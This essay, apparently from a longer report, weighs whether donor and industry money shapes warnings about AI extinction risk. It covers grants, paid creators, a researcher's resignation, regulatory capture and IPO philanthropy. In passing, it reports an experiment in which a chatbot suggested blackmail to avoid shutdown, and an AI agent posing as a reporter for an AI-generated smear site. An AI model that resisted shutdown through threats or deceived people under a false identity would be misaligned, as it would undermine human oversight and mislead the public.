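Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, gave two answers. The first was that algorithmic racism and rogue AI have the same root, because in both cases AI systems don't behave as their programmers intended. This doesn't apply to Gebru's second example, since companies used the artists' work on purpose. Levine's second answer was that too few people were paying attention to the theoretical risks because they seemed speculative, as pandemics had before the coronavirus. This reply is stronger, but it concedes the charge, because a donor who funds neglected problems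 is trying to change the agenda. Levine disputes only whether this was bad, which depends on how large the risk is.

Funding can also change what a university studies without obliging its researchers to agree with the funder. Open Philanthropy gave two Stanford professors, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, more than $1.5 million to start a research programme on existential risk at the university. Luby came to find the arguments about AI persuasive. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, and said "Not happening" to the idea of AI taking over enough computers to end humanity. He also criticised the movement for working out its ideas on online forums, where "the academic world is being cut out".

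The Post also cited a blog post in which Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that working on AI risk offered little status or money when the foundation made it a priority in 2016. This is a good defence of people who joined the field then, but it doesn't apply to a student deciding in 2023 whether to lead a club for $80,000 a year.

*“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*, a hostile Naked Capitalism commentary that quotes Politico's reporting at length, describes more than a dozen AI fellows working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded them through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some of the fellows in Congress appeared to be helping to write AI bills.

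Politico also reported that the think tank RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study AI risk. That month a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, circulated a plan to require licences for developing advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, stressed that it was "not a RAND report", and asked for it to stay off the public internet.

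The timing is weak evidence that the grant bought the plan, although it looks bad. Alstott was already a well-known effective altruist, so he may well have wanted licensing without the grant. His case fits funders choosing people who already agree with them better than it fits corruption. The secrecy is harder to defend, because people who received a licensing plan from a RAND scientist might have judged it differently if they had known who had just given RAND $5.5 million.

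Open Philanthropy answered that it had no say in choosing Horizon's fellows and didn't promote particular policies through them. If so, it wasn't dictating bills, but it still influenced which subjects Congress hears about by paying for AI fellows rather than, say, experts on housing.

Critics thought licensing would benefit the largest companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that it would entrench the lead of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Levine replied that licensing would burden the biggest companies most. Naked Capitalism dismissed this, arguing that big companies can afford the paperwork.

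Who is right depends on which projects need a licence. A $1 million licence would take 1% of the budget of a $100 million project but half the budget of a $2 million one. Requiring a licence for both would protect the large company, but the small company would pay nothing if only the $100 million project needed one.

### A movement from the top down

Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made the most sustained case that donors built the AI-risk field, though Weiss-Blatt's totals for its funding are disputed. Techdirt's *2023*, Weiss-Blatt's review of the year's "AI panic", describes a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that had received half a billion dollars from effective altruists since 2014. In Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt called the field a top-down movement that depended on a few billionaires, mainly Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried.

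The order of events supports this. In the American civil rights movement, outside money mostly arrived after the protests had begun. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, made AI risk a priority in 2016, long before PauseAI was organising marches. Even groups that look homegrown can be linked to the same donors. Humans First, a populist campaign aimed at Donald Trump's supporters, grew out of a project that the Center for AI Safety set up, with early money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*.

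Concern about AI risk predates the money, though. MIRI's founders were worrying about smarter-than-human AI in the early 2000s, and someone had to persuade billionaires before they would fund the work. Donors turned a small intellectual circle into a field with thousands of staff, but they did not start it. Neither the field's origins nor its growth has much bearing on whether its claims are true.

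In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took the argument further. He drew on Weiss-Blatt's research to blame Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Sacks took the gap as a sign that "propaganda money" had changed the American debate.

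Weiss-Blatt's claim is about who pays the organisations, while Sacks claims that the money affected American public opinion. Comparing China with the United States can't establish Sacks's claim, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. A better test would compare countries that are otherwise similar but have received very different amounts of this funding.

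Americans' worries also match the donors' message poorly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Surveys that rank worries about AI mostly support this. Donors may have made people slightly more uneasy about AI in general, but if they meant to make the public fear extinction, their spending had very little effect.

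Adelstein also called the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggest, since Weiss-Blatt's own map of it contains hundreds of separate organisations. This counts against a conspiracy but does little to show that the groups are independent, because they can make their own decisions and still all need grants from the same few people.

Adelstein said that some wealthy people taking the risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". He is right, and this is the best short answer to anyone who concludes from the donors' names that AI is safe. It doesn't answer the other two charges.

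In a statement to Roytburg, Open Philanthropy said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but "also poses some unprecedented risks", a view it attributed to leaders across the political spectrum. It rejected the idea that it was promoting science fiction. This reply, too, addresses only the charge that the risk is unreal, and does so by citing other people's agreement. It does not address Weiss-Blatt's claim that the movement is top-down.

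### Paying for videos

Since 2025 some safety groups have tried to reach the public directly by paying people who make online videos. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, explains why. ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and early 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a popular science channel, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

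The same article gives the clearest example so far of someone in this field making a message more alarming and being rewarded for it. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. When the video flopped, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. The new title had some basis in the experiment, so Spartz was emphasizing selectively rather than inventing. His reward was a larger audience, which video makers want whether or not they have a grant.

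Creators don't always agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode with ControlAI, which paid to reach his audience, told the reporter that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He wants his viewers to hear a range of views and has also interviewed critics of AI hype.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder made a more serious accusation, which Worrall publicised on September 6, 2026. She described an offer of money "to tell you AI will kill us". Safety groups openly pay people to cover AI, but the Berkeley fellowship for online creators did not set a conclusion. Offering Hossenfelder money on condition that she predict extinction would be much worse, because viewers would take a purchased opinion for a scientist's own. It would be direct evidence that a sponsor tried to buy exaggeration. But this is one person's account of one offer, and it doesn't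 show how often sponsors make such demands or how many people accept.

The industry's allies also pay for videos. According to Obsolete, a marketing agency acting on behalf of Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. The videos were meant to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans' safety. The people who accuse safety groups of paying to spread fear therefore have allies who also pay to spread fear, in this case about China.

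### A resignation in September

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune (2026) notes that Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views.

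Coxon insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. He would have done better financially to stay and keep quiet, because he gave up those shares and still had shares in OpenAI, which also stood to lose if governments took his advice.

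Several colleagues backed Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This counts against the idea that people in the industry say frightening things in public that they don't believe in private, unless Hubinger expected the alarm to benefit the company.

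Coxon was milder about Anthropic in his interview with Mills than on X, where he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. The two statements are compatible if racing is itself irresponsible, but far more people saw the one on X.

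The posts drew suspicion almost as quickly as they drew views. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the argument of researcher Parker Thayer, who called the posts the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer found that accounts belonging to people who predict AI catastrophe had spread the posts in the crucial first minutes. Many of these people belonged to networks that rely on Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that the resignation came so close to the release of a radical AI bill. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, agreed that someone had been preparing a "psy op" for a long time.

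People who expect AI to kill everyone would share a post like Coxon's without being told to, so Thayer's finding shows that a network exists but not that it planned the resignation. Leike's post in 2024 had many of the same potential supporters and did much worse. Those supporters had much more money by 2026, which slightly helps Thayer's case, but a summer of AI break-ins had also given the public a reason to pay attention.

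Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, makes a more careful case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He points out that Coxon was involved with effective altruism before he worked on a leading AI model. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, Moskovitz's foundation gave him a scholarship of $20,159, though Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip at this point". 80,000 Hours had long advised people like him to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

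Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt", but complains that the public heard about a programmer who became alarmed by his own work, when Coxon had probably been worried before he started. If that is right, the resignation is weaker evidence than a sceptic's change of mind would have been. This would be a selection effect, which doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A scholarship from four years earlier is also a poor explanation for giving up shares that were probably worth far more.

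Bass (2026) instead attacks METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. By Bass's figures, the Anthropic shares held by Moskovitz's foundation rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass concludes that METR depends on Anthropic's success and is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll". METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and has moved away from Moskovitz's money, so the payroll claim is wrong. A weaker claim of financial dependence is harder to dismiss, since Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depends on two companies selling shares to the public.

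That kind of dependence might make safety groups too gentle with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about AI, told the Washington Post that advocates aren't raising the alarm to help the companies. But he said many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. A donor's shares in Anthropic could explain why a group hesitates to demand a halt, but they explain less well why MIRI demands one.

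### Who was doing the attacking?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston tried to find out where these attacks were coming from. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine themes, including effective altruism as a "doomer cult", the safety movement's supposed ties to the "woke left", and criticism of METR. These themes had all been around for a long time, and all surged immediately after Coxon resigned.

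Johnston found that much of the material came from or spread through accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House and political groups working for them. He names Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and the *All-In* podcast, among others. The White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". But Johnston also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including some on the left who think companies invented the danger as hype.

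Johnston searched for hostile posts and then looked at who had written them, so his results can show that industry accounts were prominent among the attackers but not that they organised the attacks. Professional advocates post a lot about any subject they work on. If he had run the same search for posts praising Coxon, many of the busiest accounts would probably have belonged to people with safety funding, which is roughly what Thayer found. Both men inferred a campaign from who was spreading the message.

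Johnston is also an interested party, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to be more open. A Future of Life Institute podcast interviewed him about applying the tactics of animal rights groups to those companies, and about OpenAI's subpoena of his organisation. His analysis is more useful because he admits things that don't help his side, writing that the safety groups are well funded and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

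An earlier Model Republic investigation examined a news site called The Wire by Acutus. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that PauseAI received questions in February from Michael Chen, supposedly a reporter for the site. Chen did not exist, and Model Republic concluded that he was an AI agent, that AI generated almost the entire site, and that its ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI. PauseAI and Model Republic both oppose OpenAI, so the ownership claim deserves more caution than the finding that the reporter was fake.

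### The critics' own interests

Many of the people who tell the public to follow the money have money or attention at stake themselves.

| Critic | Accusation | The critic's own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Researchers are "paid to be doomers" | His firm invests in AI companies and helped to fund Leading the Future |
| Sacks | Donors manufactured distrust of AI | He is a venture capitalist and has since launched his own AI super PAC |
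| Musk | Coxon's warning was part of a "psy op" | He owns an AI company |
| Nathan Leamer | A "huge ecosystem" pushes doom regardless of the consequences | He runs Build American AI |
| Gebru | Extinction has "hijacked" the conversation | Her own subject, present harms, competes for the same attention |

Leamer's remark comes from a New York Post article that Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls deceptive. The Post article used the disputed $5.9 billion total as its figure for the other side's spending.

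The critics' financial interests are a reason to give their opinions less weight, just as a safety group's grants are for its opinions, but they don't refute any of the three charges. Open Philanthropy paid for the campus clubs whether or not Andreessen is biased. Much of the case that donors set the agenda rests on grant records that anyone can check, so it hardly matters who points them out. The critics' investments matter more when they claim the risk is unreal, because that claim depends far more on their judgement.

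Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Washington Post that the money on both sides has polarised the field. As a result, she said, politicians treat AI safety as something to embrace or reject, while the technology's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

The industry is sometimes more open about its funding than the safety movement. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* complains that the safety movement has used a 501(c)(4) group to hide the source of its election money, whereas Leading the Future names all its direct donors. But Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, which almost certainly has donors it doesn't name. Transformer's complaint is more credible than most in this dispute because Transformer shares donors with the movement it criticises.

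## Do AI companies and their shareholders gain from warnings of catastrophe?

Sacks and Andreessen think donors have turned the public against AI by paying people to talk about catastrophe. Other critics, many of them on the left, think AI companies profit from the same talk. In their view, executives who warn that AI might kill everyone are advertising their products, distracting people from the harm those products already do, or asking for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

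### From tobacco to AI

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, made the charge in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, by its head of journalism (Kayser-Bril, 2026), begins with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where cigarette executives discussed the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly. Other industries copied them, and experts for Meta and YouTube were still arguing in court in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction.

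According to Kayser-Bril, AI executives' strategy is to talk about future harms rather than cast doubt on present ones. If AI might wipe out civilisation, discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and the companies can argue that only they can control what they have built.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. In March 2023 Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. Kayser-Bril cites American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 that listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. But in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American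 companies had designed, and he writes that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the act.

He adds that Musk had used the trick before, promoting an imaginary transport system called the hyperloop in 2013 to block plans for a high-speed train in California. Kayser-Bril doesn't think the executives needed a secret meeting to coordinate. He thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it, while politicians and journalists found it easier to relate to than statistical bias.

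Parts of this sequence are weaker than they look. Nonprofits organised both 2023 letters, and Altman refused to sign the first. A White House report from October 2016 did mention that superintelligent machines might drive humans extinct, though it advised officials not to let such distant worries shape policy. (Kayser-Bril may have had another American document in mind.) The final AI Act also placed extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which is odd if they were using talk of extinction to escape the Act.

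The industry's own political spending doesn't fit the theory well either. Andreessen's firm funds Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants lighter regulation, and Andreessen says the danger is imaginary. If warnings of extinction were the best protection against regulation, his firm would do better to fund those warnings. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not make people less worried about present harms, which counts against the distraction charge.

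Kayser-Bril points out that the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophic risk, always played down the danger of its reactors. He takes the contrast as a sign of how radical the AI companies' approach is. But it is also a reason to doubt that the approach is a sales strategy, since companies with dangerous products have usually thought that frightening people was bad for business.

### Did the companies invent the worry?

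Scott Alexander, a blogger who has helped decide on AI safety grants, calls all the corporate explanations "clearly false". His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) gives three reasons: independent experts are just as worried, company leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, Alexander cites several well-known individuals and a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public, and Bengio turned to activism that year. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a research nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried,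 and Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company.

Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is a slight overstatement because Hinton had just left one. His examples still make it very hard to believe that the companies invented the danger.

They are less of a problem for Kayser-Bril, whose argument holds as long as the companies made use of an existing worry. If chemists find lead in a town's tap water and a bottled water company pays to publicise their results, the company profits from the warning even though the chemists are independent and the lead is real.

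Alexander's second reason is better evidence about motives. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to handle the risk of superintelligence. He didn't work in technology at the time. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how to raise more money and win.

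Supporters of the US Chemical Warfare Service began calling gas humane when a treaty threatened their budget. Amodei's financial interests changed far more between 2013 and 2026, but he has kept warning about the same danger. He is therefore unlikely to have taken up the belief for profit, though he could still choose his words and timing with profit in mind. His essay calling for slower AI development came out on September 12, 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic published its share prospectus. It also came out four days after Coxon's resignation and shortly after a summer of AI break-ins, and either could explain the timing.

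David Krueger, an AI researcher, took a position between Alexander's and the critics' when he spoke to Canadian members of parliament. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, but he acknowledged that executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. He thinks they are frightened of what they are building and want someone to stop the race. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he valued Coxon's posts as evidence of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic think.

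### Would it be good business?

Alexander's third reason, that the plots would be foolish, depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, and a public warning raises by two percentage points the chance of a law that would halve its value. On average, the warning costs shareholders $15 billion, or 1% of the company. If it also leads customers and investors to value the company more than 1% higher, shareholders gain overall. Neither a net gain nor a net loss would be very surprising.

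Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks warnings of catastrophe raise AI companies' value because they make the technology sound powerful, and investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars want the most powerful technology in history. The tech critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, similarly argues that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors.

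Serazio, a professor of communication, accepts that the warnings may be sincere but calls them part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so Alexander's points about sincerity do not rebut his argument. The companies' paid advertising to ordinary customers, however, makes AI seem helpful and rather homely. In more than seventy commercials, Serazio found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, and he describes advertisements in which AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter.

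Warnings of danger might impress investors more. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offers a way to check, because a company has to describe itself at length to potential investors. Anthropic warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its section on risks ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). However, companies use these sections to list every risk their lawyers can think of, partly because shareholders can sue over risks they weren't told about. The warning is therefore weak evidence of either hype or sincerity.

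The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in its prospectus, plays the danger down "quite a lot" and tries to sound like a normal company. He might find almost any prospectus too mild, but if Anthropic meant the danger to excite investors, the prospectus was the place to emphasize it. The critics can reply that investors had already heard the dramatic version from Amodei in September.

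The September warnings didn't frighten investors away. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each and sold them for $83, raising $81.3 billion and valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company's rapid growth is enough to explain the demand, so the price doesn't show that the warnings helped.

### How a sincere warning can pay

Before ringing the opening bell on Anthropic's first day of trading, Amodei said that AI would go very differently if people were "obsessed with safety", and that Anthropic had been from the start (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)). An airline that advertises its safety record gains when passengers worry about crashes, provided they worry more about other airlines. Anthropic can gain from fear of AI in the same way, without inventing the danger. The gain is less obvious for a company with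 no special reputation for safety.

Fear of AI can also justify building it. Alexander himself has defended a "plan C", in which the more careful companies develop dangerous AI as fast as they can, get well ahead of everyone else and use the extra time to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is functionally the same as the plan of people who openly want to dominate the technology. In both cases, "we are the good guys" becomes a reason to accelerate. (Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute most of its endowment, so he has his own side in this argument.)

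A company that believes in plan C needs huge sums to stay ahead, and it can cite safety as the reason to raise them. Its leaders may be sincere. This case for funding requires believing both that AI is dangerous and that the danger is smaller in their hands than in anybody else's. MIRI holds the first belief but rejects the second, so it asks for a halt.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Regulatory capture doesn't require insincere warnings either. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, by the philosopher LaBossiere (2026), describes rules as walls that well-funded AI companies can climb but new competitors can't. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, said at a Reuters event that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly (Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*). His complaint is more credible because he invests in Anthropic and could profit from an oligopoly, although he has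 other technology companies to protect.

Safety advocates may have paid too little attention to regulatory capture. In a comment on *ai regulation is unsafe*, a LessWrong forum post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that he had seen little thought from supporters of regulation about how capture could make extinction more likely. For example, a captured regulator might approve a dangerous model because its developer had helped write the test.

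Technology blogger Rod Trent writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that Amodei's call to slow the "frontier", meaning the most capable models, "functions like a moat". But a limit that binds only the most capable models could have the opposite effect, because the leaders would have to wait while everyone else catches up. As with licensing, the limit would protect the leaders from competition if smaller developers had to comply too. The leaders could also keep their advantage by using stronger models internally that they are not allowed to sell.

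The federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in October 2026, is a better guide to what the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, a bill already proposed in Congress, and says Anthropic's version is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would like passed (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

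Overriding state laws would have spared both Anthropic and its competitors some rules. The draft is therefore better evidence that Anthropic wanted lighter or simpler regulation than that it wanted to exclude competitors. It also suggests that a company's essays can be more alarming than the legislation it proposes.

### The philanthropists' new shares

AI companies may soon influence the debate more through their employees' fortunes than through their own statements. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). As The Next Web explains, Berger's number comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation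 and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion to give, and assumed they would spend 10% of it each year:

$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

Both numbers could easily be wrong. At a payout rate of 5% a year, roughly the minimum for American private foundations, the total would be $18.5 billion. Many employees will use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no minimum annual payout. The model is also based on the assumption that both companies would list their shares.

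In October, the pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their shares was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price (Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the listing price it was worth $112 billion, about three times the $37.8 billion that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* had estimated. The pledge grew because the shares had become more valuable, not because the founders had promised a larger share of their wealth.

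The table applies two share prices to the estimates reported by Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Pledge | At the $83 listing price | At $87.64, on November 23 | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% | $112 billion | $118 billion | Some after about six months, the rest within a year |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $70 billion | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
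| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $66 billion | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

Together they come to about $263 billion at the later price, but the founders' part is the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the recipients, amounts or dates. The share price is also unstable. It opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, which cut the value of the founders' pledges by $32 billion. That loss is about 32 times what Coefficient plans to commit to AI risk in 2026.

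Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share, and Anthropic has named the effects of AI on jobs as a possible use for its fund. But the AI safety field is small enough that even a modest share would add substantially to its funding. Three percent of Ransohoff's $37 billion would be about $1.1 billion a year, more than the initial projection for Coefficient's entire 2026 AI budget.

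### Which way the shares push

A donor who got rich at Anthropic probably believes that AI is powerful and may be dangerous. An applicant who thinks AI is overrated will have trouble impressing that donor, so the new money tends to go to people who are worried. Coefficient's funding already has this selection effect, but the new money comes from many more donors.

The same donor's wealth depends on Anthropic's success, and a worldwide halt to AI development would destroy much of it. Because the founders have pledged shares to charity, grant applicants may have the most to lose from a successful campaign for a halt. If a founder owns $100 of shares and has pledged $80 of them, a halt that cuts the price in half would cost the founder $10 and the charities $40.

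The shares therefore give grantees a reason to sound alarmed about the technology and a reason to avoid demands that would hurt the companies. The safest message for an applicant is that AI is extremely dangerous and that careful developers need more research and better tests. That message may well be correct, and many people believed it when there was no money in it. But an applicant who wants a halt, or thinks Anthropic has behaved recklessly, now has a reason to be less vocal about it.

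The pressure depends on who controls the gift. Employees will choose for themselves, and Berger describes them as "just a bunch of individuals", some of whom may want to fund Anthropic's critics. The public benefit fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving (Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*), but a research group supported by the fund would still be criticising its own funder if it criticised Anthropic. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, is already in that position because Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026 from money outside the fund.

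Coefficient is an intermediary between donors and grantees, and Berger insists it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Its grantees may never meet the donors behind their grants, but Coefficient itself has to win those donors over. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

The Next Web warns that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink just as the need for it grows. Whether the need grows depends on why the shares fall. If AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped, there may be less to check. If an AI system causes a disaster, the shares could collapse just when METR and Redwood are needed most. Donors could protect the funding by selling their shares early and keeping the proceeds in cash or a mix of other investments, which would also reduce grantees' financial interest in Anthropic's share price. Most of Anthropic's employees can't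 sell until spring.

MIRI's demand for a worldwide moratorium and SaferAI's three downgrades of Anthropic show that people in the field still criticise the companies freely. However, most of the field's funding so far has come from money made from Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency, though some of those donors later bought shares in Anthropic. A better test of that freedom will come after the spring of 2027, when groups that have criticised Anthropic start applying to its shareholders for funding.

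## Is there evidence that funding changes what organisations say about AI risk?

Until then, anyone testing the accusation has to rely on what people have said, when they said it and what they lost by saying it. This evidence is fairly good for judging whether people who warn about AI mean it, but much worse for judging whether funders chose those who were already the most worried.

### Which came first, the warnings or the money?

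MIRI's founders were worrying about smarter-than-human AI more than ten years before Open Philanthropy made the subject a priority in 2016, and Dario Amodei was discussing it in 2013. Hardly anybody was offering grants for such work then, so they can't have adopted the belief to win them.

Expert forecasts from those years are another check. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), based on a poll first reported in 2014, found that the median expert saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040 to 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters a similar question in the spring of 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), found that, if AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

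Between the two polls, yearly spending on AI safety grew from under $10 million to roughly $1 billion, but the experts' central date hardly changed. If the money had been making experts see AI risk as more urgent, the date should have moved earlier. The comparison is rough because the two polls defined the milestone differently and asked different people. In a separate series of surveys, the date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but ChatGPT also became famous in that period.

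Timing is a weaker defence for 80,000 Hours. It put AI at the top of its list in 2016, the same year that Open Philanthropy, later its largest funder, made AI a priority. Both used the same method and had just watched a computer beat a champion at Go, so timing can't show who influenced whom. It also can't rule out the influence of money on people who joined the field after 2020, because the field already offered salaries by then.

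Even for the founders, an early start rules out only the possibility that they adopted their belief for money. Funding could still have affected which views were heard, because many people who thought about AI in 2005 weren't worried, and donors who later looked for someone to fund had no reason to approach them.

### What do researchers outside the field say?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In the 2024 round, it surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe people out or leave them permanently powerless, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Few respondents are likely to live on safety grants, so their answers are strong evidence that the worry isn't confined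 to people paid by donors.

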